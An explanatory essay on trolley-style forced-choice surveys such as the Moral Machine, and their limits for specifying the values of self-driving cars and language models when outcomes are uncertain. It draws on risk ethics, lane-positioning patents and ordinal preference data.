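# Forced-choice dilemmas and the specification of AI values under uncertainty

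## What is a forced-choice dilemma, and how is it used to specify AI values?

The Moral Machine is a website that asks visitors what a self-driving car should do in an unavoidable accident. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and elsewhere opened it in June 2016. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) describes one of its questions, in which a car's brakes suddenly fail. If the car stays on course, it will kill two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing the road against the signal. If it swerves, its three passengers will die: a man, a woman and a boy. The visitor clicks on one of the two outcomes and has no button for choosing a third path or declining to answer.

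A forced-choice dilemma is a question that allows only two answers, each with a stated harm, and doesn't allow abstention. Researchers use these questions for elicitation, which means finding out someone's values or preferences from their answers or choices. Some also want to use the answers for value specification, which means deciding which aims, priorities and limits an AI system should follow. Most of the early work concerned self-driving cars, and researchers have since put similar questions to language models.

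### From a runaway tram to the self-driving car

The format comes from moral philosophy. Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, described the driver of a runaway tram who can only choose between two tracks, one with five workmen on it and the other with one man. Whoever is on the track he takes will die. Foot took it for granted that the driver should steer towards the one man, and compared him with a judge who can stop a murderous riot only by having an innocent man executed. Both cases exchange one life for five, yet most people accept the first and find the second appalling. The doctrine of the double effect, which Catholic writers invoke, explains the contrast by intention, because the driver only foresees a death while the judge aims at one. Foot preferred to explain it by the duties involved. The driver will injure someone whichever way he steers,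 so he should do the least injury he can. The judge would injure someone in order to help others, and the duty not to injure people is in general stricter than the duty to help them.

Foot remarked that in real life it would hardly ever be certain that the man on the track in her example would die, since he might find a foothold on the side of the tunnel and cling on. She deliberately treated the outcomes as certain, as a control, because she wanted to find out whether intention matters in itself, apart from any difference in how certain the deaths are.

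Thomson's *The Trolley Problem* (1985) replaced the driver with a bystander at a switch. The bystander kills nobody if he does nothing, so Foot's explanation does not cover him, yet turning the trolley still seems permissible to most people. According to Nyholm's *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem* (2023), philosophers such as Thomson and Frances Kamm use "the trolley problem" to name the general puzzle of why some people, using some methods, may kill a smaller number to save a greater one, while others, using other methods, may not.

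Nyholm also traces the use of the case in discussions of machines. In 1996 Kamm imagined a self-driving ambulance that someone must program in advance, either to reach the hospital as fast as possible even if it hits pedestrians, or never to hit them. Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen suggested in 2009 that driverless trains might be among the first machines to face trolley cases, and Patrick Lin suggested the same about cars in 2015. LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, shows that several researchers in machine ethics came to use dilemmas as benchmarks, scoring a system by how closely it matches a set of human answers. LaCroix objects that such a score measures agreement with average opinion, which is a poor proxy for whether a decision is right.

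### Where the answers are meant to go

Values can enter an AI system through its cost function, a formula that gives every available action a number so that the system can pick the action with the lowest one. If the formula gives hitting a pedestrian a higher number than hitting a wall, a self-driving car choosing between the two will steer for the wall. Somebody has to set these numbers, and people's answers to dilemmas look like a possible source for them. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (2018) treats each Moral Machine dilemma as a trade-off of values along a few abstract moral dimensions. Its model infers a person's principles from a limited number of answers, and the paper presents the model as a way an AI agent could decide in a dilemma.

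Values can also enter through preference data, meaning records of which of two options people chose. Developers train a model to predict the choices and then let the model rank new options. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, did this with about 18.25 million Moral Machine comparisons from 1.3 million people. They wrote each outcome as a list of numbers, *x*, which records features such as how many victims there are and how old they are. For each voter they estimated a matching list of weights, *β*. The utility of an outcome for that voter is on average *β · x*, the sum of all the features, each multiplied by its weight. Since people do not answer with perfect consistency, the model adds random noise, and the probability that a voter picks outcome *x* over outcome *z* becomes

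P(*x* over *z*) = Φ(*β · (x − z)*),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If two outcomes score equally, the model predicts an even split. If one scores a full point higher, the model predicts that the voter will pick it about 84 percent of the time. Noothigattu and colleagues then averaged the weights of all the voters. In an emergency, the car would take whichever available outcome has the highest utility under the averaged weights. They proved that, within this model, many common voting rules would accept that outcome as a winner. With its sign reversed, the same utility could serve as a cost function.

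The remaining route is written guidance on which priorities and limits designers, or the system itself, should respect. For cars, Awad and colleagues point to the rules that a German ethics commission proposed in 2017. Rule 7 puts human life above animal life in a dilemma. Rule 9 forbids any distinction by personal features such as age, and leaves open whether a car may sacrifice a few people to spare many. Survey results are meant to show drafters where the public will accept such rules and where it will object, not to be copied into the text. In the German case, the public would probably object to the ban on age distinctions, because most respondents want to favour children.

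### The social dilemma study

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016) began the large surveys about self-driving cars, with six online surveys of US residents between June and November 2015. In the first, 76 percent of 182 participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. They also rated how makers should program cars, from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise the number of casualties), and the median answer was 85. The second survey, with 451 participants, varied the number of pedestrians between 1 and 100. Only 23 percent approved of the sacrifice when it would save a single pedestrian, and approval rose with the number of pedestrians saved.

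People were less willing to buy such a car than to approve of it. The third survey asked 259 people to imagine themselves in the car with another person, in some cases a family member. Even with a relative on board, they rated the sacrifice above the midpoint of the morality scale. But their median likelihood of buying a car that would make this sacrifice was 19 out of 100, against 50 for a car that prioritizes its passengers. In the fourth survey, 267 participants divided 100 points among different algorithms. The algorithm that kills its passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality, 50 for use in other people's cars, and 33 as something to buy.

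The last two surveys were about the law. In one, the average agreement of 376 participants with legally enforcing the sacrifice was below the midpoint of the scale in every scenario. In the other, the median likelihood of buying a car among 393 participants was 59 without regulation and 21 with it.

Bonnefon and colleagues call this pattern a social dilemma, because people seem to agree that everyone would be better off if all cars minimised casualties, yet each person has a reason to ride in a car that does not. Regulation is the usual remedy, but they warned that in this case it might delay the adoption of safer cars and so cause more deaths than it prevented. The figures are based on stated intentions about a product that was not yet on sale, from a paid online sample that may not represent the country, and the researchers did not assume that the gap would persist. They also noted that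 their scenarios contained no uncertainty about outcomes. They thought a fuller discussion would have to consider, for example, whether a car may swerve into a wall to avoid a motorcycle because its own passenger is more likely to survive than the rider.

### The Moral Machine

The same three researchers and their colleagues used the Moral Machine to ask about many more features at once. The site gathered 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Each dilemma sets one group of one to five characters against another, and a program varies nine factors: species (humans or pets), number, age, sex, fitness, social status, whether pedestrians are crossing legally, whether the characters are passengers or pedestrians, and whether the car must swerve to save them. Each session has 13 dilemmas, with two focused on each of the first six factors and one entirely random. The other three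 factors vary at random in every dilemma.

Awad and colleagues described every outcome as certain. The car in their scenarios is certain to recognise a child as a child, and the people in its path are certain to die. They called these assumptions technologically unrealistic but necessary to keep the project tractable.

Their measure, the average marginal component effect, is the change in the probability that a character survives when one of its attributes changes, averaged over all combinations of the other attributes. For age the effect was 0.49, meaning respondents were 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than elderly ones. When a dilemma sets the young against the old, exactly one side survives, so a gap of that size corresponds to sparing the young in roughly three quarters of the choices.

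This number does not show how individual respondents chose. It would be the same if three quarters of them always saved the young and the rest always saved the old, or if every respondent saved the young three times out of four. It also does not measure the relative value of lives. Noothigattu and colleagues make this point about a study of kidney allocation, where a 0.9 probability that people prefer a young patient to an old one does not mean that the young patient has nine times the value to society.

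Worldwide, respondents' strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They also favoured women, the fit and people of high status, but less strongly. The researchers then compared the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents each and found three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and many European countries, the Eastern cluster many Confucian and Islamic countries, and the Southern cluster Latin America together with France and some territories under French influence. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. Southern respondents also had a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets. Respondents were self-selected, so none of these averages comes from a representative sample of a country.

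In 2018, Awad and colleagues offered the three strong preferences as building blocks for discussion and warned policymakers against treating the data as decisive. They wrote that a government might well refuse to favour children, but would then have to explain the refusal to a public that disagreed. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) went further in *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines*, a reply to their critics. They argued that policy experts, not a referendum, should settle ethical trade-offs, and that the responses are not sufficient on their own to inform the programming of cars. They had deliberately left out options such as driving more slowly, so that visitors had to make a hard choice.

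Three members of the Moral Machine team (Awad, Dsouza and Rahwan) also worked on the 2017 voting system, which automates decisions from these same answers, but it would be wrong to say that the team as a whole wanted to build a popular vote into cars. Even the voting system applies only as a last resort, when every technical way of avoiding the dilemma has failed and the law does not dictate what to do.

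### Risk and expected deaths

On a real road, nobody can know in advance which outcome will occur, and this is called uncertainty. A risk is a possible harm whose probability someone knows or can estimate. Probabilities are unknown when nobody can estimate them, for instance when a new program has no crash record on a certain kind of road.

Suppose 100 cyclists use a street, and a company can choose between two settings for how its self-driving vans overtake them. Under setting A, each cyclist independently has a 1 percent probability of dying within the year. Under setting B, one particular cyclist, who must join traffic at a blind corner, will certainly die, and the other 99 are safe. These risks are far higher than real ones, to keep the arithmetic simple.

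The expected number of deaths is the sum of each possible number of deaths multiplied by its probability. Setting B always results in one death, so its expected number is 1. In setting A, there is about a 37 percent probability that nobody dies, another 37 percent that one cyclist dies, and 26 percent that two or more do. The expected number is again 1, which is also the sum of the hundred individual risks of 0.01.

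An ex ante judgement considers each person's prospects before anyone knows the outcome. Setting A looks much better ex ante for the cyclist at the corner, whose probability of death falls from 100 percent to 1 percent. An ex post judgement considers the harms and benefits that people end up with. If exactly one cyclist dies under setting A, the loss is one life, the same as under setting B. The person who dies under setting A is a statistical victim, someone whose identity nobody could have known beforehand. Moving from B to A is a risk shift because it lowers the probability of harm for one person and raises it for 99 others.

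Much of what a self-driving car does has this structure on a smaller scale. In *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Krügel (2024) gives the example of a car that moves slightly to one side within its lane, making a collision less likely for one road user and more likely for another. He reports that almost every critical discussion of dilemma surveys stresses that they leave out risk and uncertainty, and many of the same critics object that they offer only two choices. Awad and colleagues (2020), who also had to answer the complaint that dilemma accidents are too rare to matter, conceded that answers to all-or-nothing dilemmas do not solve the problem of distributing small risks, but called them a useful starting point for studying it.

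The critics argue that most of the morally weighty decisions AI systems make shift small risks among many people. They also argue that a person's answer about whom to sacrifice, when one of two harms is certain to happen, does not settle how a system should make those decisions.

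## Which decisions that affect people's lives do AI systems make?

While it is moving, a self-driving car constantly sets its speed, its distance from the vehicle ahead and its position in the lane. Changing any of these usually shifts risk from some people to others. Goodall (2016), in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, counts these choices among a car's ethical decisions, even when nobody is in immediate danger. A human driver who steers around a jaywalker accepts a small risk to protect someone to whom she owes no legal duty, probably by instinct. Programmers have to decide how the car will respond in such situations, sometimes years before a crash. The software repeats their decision on every trip, so any imbalance in risk leads to extra crashes for some people.

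In one of Goodall's examples, a company might program its cars to stay further behind vehicles, mostly heavy ones, that do unusually great damage to whatever they hit. The cars would then hit small, cheap vehicles disproportionately often. If mainly people on low incomes own these, the public could see the setting as discriminatory, although its designers only wanted to improve safety.

Driving faster saves time but reduces safety. In 2015 the US Department of Transportation recommended valuing the prevention of one death at $9.4 million and an hour of a traveller's time at $13.30. At those rates, preventing one death is worth about 707,000 hours of travel time. A rule that makes cars slow down before every crossing would therefore be worthwhile only if it added less than that much travel time for each death it prevented.

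The car also has to act on uncertain readings. Goodall imagines one that calculates a 90 percent chance that a pedestrian is on the pavement ahead, a 70 percent chance that she will run into the road, and a 98 percent chance that its blind spot is clear. If the 70 percent applies only when the pedestrian is there, the chance that someone runs out is 63 percent, compared with a 2 percent chance that a vehicle is in the blind spot. Whether the car should change lanes also depends on how bad each collision would be, which someone must have quantified beforehand.

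The best-known incidents on real roads look more like these decisions than like a choice between victims. Nyholm recalls that a Google car hit a bus in 2016, and the company then promised software that would predict buses better. In the same year, a man died in a Tesla on "autopilot" whose sensors had not distinguished a white truck from the bright sky. Krügel describes a Waymo taxi that drove on the wrong side of the road for almost half a minute to pass people on unicycles and scooters, presumably leaving more room for them and less for oncoming traffic. Cruise, another taxi company, lost its San Francisco licence in October 2023 after one of its cars ran over a pedestrian and dragged her several metres. Krügel notes that self-driving cars often can't reliably detect that they have hit something, and that current regulations do not require them to. A few incidents that made the news are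 little evidence of how common such situations are, but whom the car should sacrifice was not the central question in any of the published accounts.

### Two Google patents

In the patent *Consideration of risks in active sensing for an autonomous vehicle*, Google engineers Teller and Lombrozo (2015) describe how a car could weigh such risks. Their example is a car that has stopped behind a large truck and cannot see the traffic light properly. Moving into the left lane would give it a better view but could lead to a collision. The car calculates a "risk penalty" for each bad event by multiplying how bad the event would be (its magnitude) by its probability.

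| Bad event | Magnitude | Probability | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The large truck hits the car | 5,000 | 0.01% | 0.5 |
| An oncoming vehicle hits the car | 20,000 | 0.01% | 2 |
| A vehicle hits the car from behind | 10,000 | 0.03% | 3 |
| The car hits a pedestrian who runs into the road | 100,000 | 0.001% | 1 |
| The camera loses information it has now | 10 | 10% | 1 |
| Another sensor loses information it has now | 2 | 25% | 0.5 |

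The penalties add up to 8. Complete knowledge of the light is worth 100 points, and changing lanes raises the probability of reading the light correctly from 60 to 90 percent, so the expected gain is 30. Subtracting the penalties leaves 22, which is above the threshold of 10 that the inventors use in their example, so the car changes lanes. If the car had planned to turn right at the light, being in the left lane would get in the way and add a penalty of 50. The score would drop to −28, and the car would stay behind the truck.

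Teller and Lombrozo chose these figures for illustration, so they don't establish what Google's values are. But the method requires someone to choose figures of this kind. In the table, a 1 in 100,000 chance of hitting a pedestrian counts as much as a 1 in 10 chance of losing some camera information, and the planned right turn counts fifty times as much as either. The inventors would also allow penalties for annoying passengers, or a higher magnitude for hitting an ambulance than for hitting an ordinary car. The car can calculate the risk for many possible movements to the left, from one millimetre to two metres, and take one that balances risk against information, so it isn't limited to a choice between moving over and staying where it is. Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's car project, obtained a further patent by Teller and Lombrozo (2022) under the same title.

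The other patent, Dolgov and Urmson's *Controlling vehicle lateral lane positioning* (2013), proposes that a car with a truck on one side and a small car on the other should move away from the truck and towards the small car. The stated reason is that trucks tend to wobble. Pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists get extra room because a collision with them would have more severe consequences. The distance to a pedestrian can be a hard constraint, which the car may never violate, while the distance to a guard rail or a small car can be reduced if necessary. Dolgov and Urmson suggest basing suitable distances partly on observations of human drivers. A car built this way could distribute risk as human drivers do without anyone having examined that distribution.

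Goodall, who discusses a later patent on the same method, presumes that the car keeps away from the truck because a crash with the small car would be less severe. Whatever the reason, he expects that over millions of miles truck drivers would have slightly fewer crashes than drivers of small cars, who never consented to the extra risk. He thinks this may be legal but seems unfair. He also thinks the public might accept it if the company disclosed and justified the rule.

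The patents are good evidence that engineers at the company regarded lane position and lane changes as a matter of weighing risks, but they don't prove that any car on the road works this way. Krügel and his co-author Matthias Uhl point out in a 2024 study that the patents don't specify who sets the magnitudes or how.

### A headache and a warning threshold

Chatbots that answer questions about symptoms also have to weigh risks. In an example with invented figures, a million users describe a headache to a chatbot in one year, and 50 of them have a dangerous bleed in the brain. The chatbot estimates the probability of a bleed from each description and urges the user to go to hospital if the estimate is above a threshold. If the company lowers the threshold, the chatbot catches 10 more bleeds and sends 20,000 more people to hospital.

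Only one in 2,000 of these additional visitors has a bleed. If early treatment saves half of the ten who do, the lower threshold prevents five deaths. The other 19,990 people lose an evening and perhaps some money, and a few may be harmed by a procedure they didn't need. If one needless visit in 100,000 ended in death, these visits would cause an expected 0.2 deaths, and the lower threshold would clearly save lives overall. At a rate of about one in 4,000, it would cause as many deaths as it prevents.

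The lower threshold is meant to protect most of the users who bear its burden, since none of them knows beforehand who has a bleed. But 20,000 extra visitors also lengthen the wait for other patients, many of whom have never used the assistant. Those patients become more likely to be harmed, so the new threshold shifts risk onto them.

Whoever sets the threshold determines how many bleeds go unnoticed and how many people make a needless trip, even though no single answer sacrifices anybody. Under the higher threshold, the assistant advises these 20,000 users to rest and watch their symptoms, which is good advice for 1,999 out of every 2,000. The remaining one has a bleed, but their description looked no more alarming than the others. A company cannot avoid having a threshold by not thinking about it, because an assistant that recommends the hospital only some of the time has one in effect,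 even if nobody chose it.

A general chatbot may have no explicit threshold, but its answer to a common question has a similar effect. In another example with invented figures, a million people ask whether they can take a certain painkiller every day, and the answer leaves out a warning that matters to one in 10,000 of them, so 100 people miss a warning they need. A longer list of warnings would reach those people but might also put off some who would benefit from the drug.

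### Can a car face a trolley case at all?

The complaint that trolley cases distract from ordinary risk is older than the debate about self-driving cars. In 2012, the legal scholar Barbara Fried argued that philosophers should drop the trolley problem. She thought it had focused them on freakish choices in which deaths are certain, while most of the harm people do to strangers comes from everyday activities that carry some risk.

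According to *Why the moral machine is a monster* (2019), a philosopher's attack on the Moral Machine, engineers who build self-driving cars complain that the trolley framing focuses on extremely rare cases and distracts from more likely, and therefore more pressing, ones.

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argued in 2018 that these cases should be rare, because a trolley case requires both a crash that the car cannot avoid and enough control for the car to select who gets hit. A car going slowly enough to manoeuvre with control can usually avoid the crash, and one going too fast to avoid it will probably not have enough control to steer towards a particular victim.

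Rebecca Davnall, also a philosopher, reached a stronger conclusion in 2020 from the physics of driving. She argues that when people or vehicles are within the braking distance of a car in working order, braking hard in a straight line is always safer than swerving. Her argument does not cover the Moral Machine's example, in which the brakes have failed, but cases that depend on brake failure are presumably rare as well.

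In *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, Lawlor (2022) argues on moral grounds for a related rule. He holds that a car should not swerve to avoid someone in its path if swerving would put other people at risk, even if a bystander at the switch ought to divert the trolley. If he is right, an answer to the original trolley case does not apply to a car even when the two situations look alike.

Defenders of dilemmas have replied with examples. Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, repeats one in which a car is crossing a two-lane bridge when a bus swerves into its lane. The car can brake and hit the bus, or swerve and hit the side of the bridge. This seems possible, but Himmelreich claims only that such cases are unlikely. Estimating how unlikely they are requires crash data rather than thought experiments.

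Even if Davnall is right about emergencies, her rule doesn't help with the lane position patent or with following distance. Krügel and Uhl make this point against both engineers and philosophers. Engineers mostly try to make collisions less probable, and the literature on dilemmas discusses only who suffers once a collision is certain, but in ordinary traffic a car's position affects both the probability and the severity of a collision. In their view, no simple heuristic such as braking can settle the resulting questions about who should bear which risk.

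### Other objections to the comparison

Critics object that trolley cases are rare, and also that they offer only two options with certain outcomes. Goodall gives the example of a child who runs into the road in front of a tunnel. The car could swerve as far as it can without hitting the wall, and the child might move far enough to survive. A question that allows only the child's death or the passenger's death leaves out this option.

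Goodall still finds such questions useful because they reveal strong agreements and disagreements among respondents and can expose a bad rule. For example, a car programmed to maximise safety that must hit one of two motorcyclists would always hit the one wearing a helmet, which many people would find unfair. But he worries about using the trolley case to represent the whole subject, because critics can then easily refute it and conclude that cars raise no ethical questions at all.

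Nyholm and Jilles Smids published a similar critique in the same year. They argued that reasoning about risks is categorically different from reasoning about known facts, and that the trolley literature says little about it. They also objected that philosophers tell students to ignore legal and moral responsibility in trolley cases, although it is among the first things people ask about after a real crash. Antti Kauppinen and Frances Kamm have since made the objection about responsibility more specific. Everyone in danger in a trolley case is equally innocent, but on the road one person's recklessness may have caused the danger, and it can then seem fair for that person to bear more of the risk.

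Himmelreich also raises an objection that would hold even if trolley cases were common. People disagree deeply about the right answer to these cases, and he thinks a society has to decide politically how its cars should behave, by looking for rules that people with different moral views can accept.

### What the defenders claim

Keeling argues that trolley cases are relevant even if no car will ever face one. Physicists use the ideal gas law although no gas is ideal, because it describes well enough how pressure, volume and temperature depend on each other in many real gases. A trolley case is similarly meant to isolate how one feature of an action affects whether the action is permissible.

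Keeling's example is a motorcyclist skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. A self-driving car could save the pedestrians by accelerating into the rider and killing him, or it could brake and let the skid continue. If only the amount of harm mattered, the car would have to ram the motorcyclist. Keeling thinks the car is allowed to brake, and concludes that it matters whether a car does harm or merely allows it. He uses the case as a counterexample to Julian De Freitas, Sam Anthony and George Alvarez, who wrote that the main safety goal of any driver is to avoid harm and that trolley dilemmas are very unlikely to improve self-driving cars. Keeling agrees that dilemmas will not make a car better at avoiding collisions, which is not their purpose. The counterexample weakens the three researchers' position less than he suggests, because a main safety goal need not be the only thing that matters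 morally. It does count against the view that a car should simply minimise expected deaths.

Keeling replies to the objection about risk that a car cannot calculate the expected value of an action until someone has settled how good or bad each possible outcome is. He claims only that trolley cases help with this step. They could help fill in the column of magnitudes in the Google patent, while the probabilities would have to come from crash records and sensors.

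This division of labour is reasonable if the magnitude of a death stays the same whatever its probability. Goodall doubts that it does. People don't apply the government's price for a statistical life when miners are trapped underground, and he suggests that the value a car assigns to a life should rise steeply as death becomes more likely. If so, magnitudes that researchers infer from cases where death is certain would be too high for a risk of 1 in 100,000. Keeling grants that trolley cases can't fully settle how a car should decide.

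By 2023 Nyholm, too, was more open to the comparison with trolley cases than his paper with Smids might suggest. He names Keeling and Andreas Wolkenstein among the philosophers who have defended the comparison in whole articles. He also cites Dietmar Hübner and Lucie White, who find useful distinctions in the early trolley papers between people who are already involved in a dangerous situation and people who are not. Nyholm rejects both relying on trolley cases alone and ignoring them. He recommends using them alongside legal reasoning and other methods, though he does not expect every researcher to use every method. He argues that even someone who rejects the comparison has to spell out what it omits, which produces a list of what matters on the road. This argument would justify studying dilemmas without justifying the use of people's answers to program a car.

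Nyholm also describes an episode that suggests companies cannot simply dismiss dilemmas as unrealistic. At a car show in Paris in 2016, a Mercedes representative told an interviewer that the company's self-driving cars would always give priority to the people inside. After a public outcry, he withdrew the remark, saying it had been taken out of context. Buyers and pedestrians may care how a car would handle a dilemma even if it hardly ever arises, and the manufacturer then has to respond.

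A group of experts who advised the European Commission treated dilemmas as extreme cases of risk management. On this view, a car distributes risk throughout a drive, and its behaviour in an unavoidable crash should follow from the principles that governed it before. Krügel and Uhl cite the group's recommendations that cars adapt their behaviour around vulnerable road users, and on the ethics of how cars continuously distribute risk in pursuit of safety and equality. Designers who follow this approach would have to justify the cars' lane positions and following distances, without needing a separate list of whom to hit.

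### The statistical trolley

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2019), in *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care*, proposed the statistical trolley as a way to connect the two kinds of question. A bull bar is a metal frame on the front of a car that protects the car in a collision but makes the collision more dangerous for a pedestrian. If enough cars have bull bars, more pedestrians will die, even though nobody who fits one is choosing a victim.

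Software can have the same effect. In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, a fleet of self-driving cars overtakes cyclists 100 million times a year. If the cars stay in the middle of the lane, each pass has a 3 in 10 million chance of killing the cyclist and a 1 in 10 million chance of killing an oncoming driver. If they move half a metre further out, the cyclist's risk falls to 1 in 10 million and the driver's rises to 2 in 10 million. The difference is negligible on a single trip, but over a year, expected cyclist deaths fall from 30 to 10 and expected driver deaths rise from 10 to 20. The actual numbers will vary somewhat, but the probability that the outer position kills no drivers is about two in a billion.

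The programmer who picks the lane position is therefore choosing between two groups of deaths, even though no car ever faces a dilemma. This supports the defenders of dilemmas on an important point. Because some people will die under either setting, the company must decide how to weigh cyclists against drivers, even if brakes improve and trolley cases are rare.

The critics are right that the decision occurs in routine overtaking. The people who will die cannot be identified in advance, so respondents cannot be told, as they are in the Moral Machine, that one is a boy and another an elderly woman. The company also has more than two options, because it can choose any position between the two or have its cars wait behind the cyclist until the road is clear.

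Krügel and Uhl argue that answers to dilemmas can be transferred to everyday traffic only if one reads the dilemmas as statistical trolleys, and that even this reading leaves something out. Suppose one setting leads to twenty collisions a year that kill one person each, and another leads to five that kill four each. Both settings cause twenty deaths a year, so someone who sees only the totals cannot say whether she would prefer frequent small accidents or rare large ones.

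## What can a choice between two certain outcomes not reveal?

Critics rarely object to the missing risks alone. *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles*, for instance, takes up several of Himmelreich's complaints, objecting that trolley cases ignore politics and the law and that philosophers simply assume a person with a huge backpack will stop the trolley. Only the last of these objections concerns uncertainty.

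The survey questions have four features that are easy to treat as one: they offer only two options, the outcomes are certain, they ask whom to sacrifice, and they do not let the respondent abstain. Keeling defines a trolley case by two available actions, known consequences and a conflict between the interests of at least two parties. The surveys add the ban on abstaining. A researcher could change any one of these features and keep the other three, and each hides something different.

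### Missing options, sacrifice and abstention

A question with two options cannot show that the respondent would have rejected both. If a survey asks whether a self-driving car should swerve left or right, respondents cannot choose braking in a straight line, which Davnall recommends in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem* (2019). Whichever direction they choose will look like a preference about who should be hit.

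Questions about sacrifice show how readily someone would harm one person to save several. Psychologists have often treated this as a measure of utilitarian thinking, but utilitarians also hold that everyone's well-being matters equally. *Beyond Sacrificial Harm* (Kahane, Everett and colleagues, 2017) measured the two attitudes separately and found them independent in the general population. People with more empathic concern cared more about distant strangers' well-being and were less willing to sacrifice anyone. The two attitudes were closely associated only in a sample of moral philosophers.

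If a company wants to know how much delay its passengers would accept to protect strangers, it is trying to measure impartial concern, so answers about sacrificing some people to save others are a poor guide. The finding applies less directly to the Moral Machine, where the deaths are usually a side effect of the car's path, not the means of saving anyone.

The effect of not letting people abstain is easier to measure. In *Indecision Modeling* (2020), McElfresh, Chan and colleagues asked 122 people 15 questions each about which of two patients should receive a kidney. Sixty had to pick a patient, and the other 62 could flip a coin instead, which they did in 275 of their 930 answers.

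The forced answers differ from what we would expect if undecided people picked at random when they had to choose. The more popular patient received 83 percent of the forced votes. Among participants who could choose a coin flip instead, counting each flip as half a vote for each patient gives that patient 77 percent. Leaving the flips out gives 89 percent, which doesn't match the forced votes either. McElfresh and colleagues list several reasons for indecision besides a tie. For example, both patients may seem too deserving to turn away, or each may have an advantage that the other lacks.

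Interviews about the same kind of choice suggest that some people, when they have to answer, rely on a single prominent feature. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) reports that eight participants settled difficult comparisons this way. One of them called a comparison "really difficult" and, being undecided, went with the number of years each patient would live. A model fitted to that answer would capture a preference for life years but not the hesitation.

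An option to express indecision may reveal less about language models than it does about people. Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) found in *Who Gets the Kidney?* that the models they tested rarely expressed indecision, even when the prompt allowed a coin flip.

### Two people who agree on every dilemma

Suppose a survey offers ten options and a button for abstaining, but every outcome is certain. Ruth, one participant, counts *n* deaths as a harm of *n*, so two deaths are twice as bad as one. Karl, another participant, counts them as a harm of *n*², so two deaths are four times as bad as one. Whenever they have to choose, both pick the option with the fewest deaths, because *n*² rises whenever *n* does. Their choices therefore would not reveal how their views differ, however many such questions they answered.

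*Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* (Thoma 2022) describes a choice that would reveal more, because its outcomes are uncertain. A self-driving car in the left lane of a British dual carriageway is approaching a person who is stumbling at the roadside. Another car, with two people in it, is approaching from behind in the right lane. If the self-driving car stays in its lane, it has a 0.3 percent chance of killing the pedestrian. If it changes lanes, there is a 0.1 percent chance of a crash that kills both people in the other car. The self-driving car's passenger is safe either way.

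| | Expected harm if the car stays | Expected harm if it changes lanes |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 0.003 × 1 = 0.003 | 0.001 × 2 = 0.002 |
| Karl | 0.003 × 1 = 0.003 | 0.001 × 4 = 0.004 |

Ruth wants the car to change lanes and Karl wants it to stay. More generally, if *f*(*n*) is the harm that someone assigns to *n* deaths, that person wants the car to stay whenever *f*(2) is more than three times *f*(1). Choices between certain outcomes show only that *f*(2) is larger than *f*(1), so the ratio could be 1.1 or 1,000.

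The problem remains even if the questions also cover age or social status. Ruth might score each victim, giving a child more points than an adult, and add up the scores. If Karl squares her total, they will still agree on every question in the Moral Machine but disagree about some risks.

Economists call information about preferences ordinal if it only ranks outcomes, and cardinal if it also measures the gaps between them. Developers who train language models on preference data also lack cardinal information. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) imagine two models compared on three prompts. The first model corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, which is worth 100 points to the developer. The second gives slightly better answers to the other two, worth 0.2 points each. The second model wins two of the three comparisons, although the developer would much prefer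 the first.

Whitfill and Slocum proved that no algorithm given only ordinal comparisons, however many, can pick the developer's favourite available model for every possible set of preferences. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) contains a related proof that training on such comparisons can produce a model far worse than the best available one, even if the comparisons are unlimited and error-free. Both results concern what an algorithm can guarantee. A developer whose preferences are about equally strong on every prompt might still do well with ordinal data, but the data would not show whether the preferences were like this.

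### Recovering a scale from lotteries

The missing information is available from choices between lotteries, meaning options that lead to different outcomes with stated probabilities. In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed how to derive a scale of utility from such choices. A person's preferences have to meet four conditions:

- The person can compare any two lotteries.
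- The preferences never run in a circle.
- No outcome is so good or bad that changes in probability cannot compensate for it.
- Someone who prefers one lottery to another also prefers a 10 percent chance of the first to a 10 percent chance of the second, if the remaining 90 percent is the same in both cases. This condition is called independence, and it applies to any other percentage too.

If all four hold, there is a utility function such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains that one can treat the preferences as basic and derive the utilities from them.

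To find Karl's scale, a researcher could ask him to choose between one certain death and a probability *p* of two deaths, with nobody dying otherwise, and vary *p* until he is indifferent. Then *f*(1) = *p* · *f*(2). Karl is indifferent at 25 percent, so he counts two deaths as four times as bad as one. Ruth is indifferent at 50 percent. In Thoma's example, the two deaths are a third as likely as the one death. A third lies between 25 and 50 percent, so Ruth and Karl disagree. The researcher needs independence to apply answers about the large probabilities in the question to the small ones on the road.

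Every question in this procedure has two options, puts lives at stake and requires an answer. It is therefore the certainty of the outcomes, not the binary format, that stops dilemma surveys from measuring trade-offs between risks.

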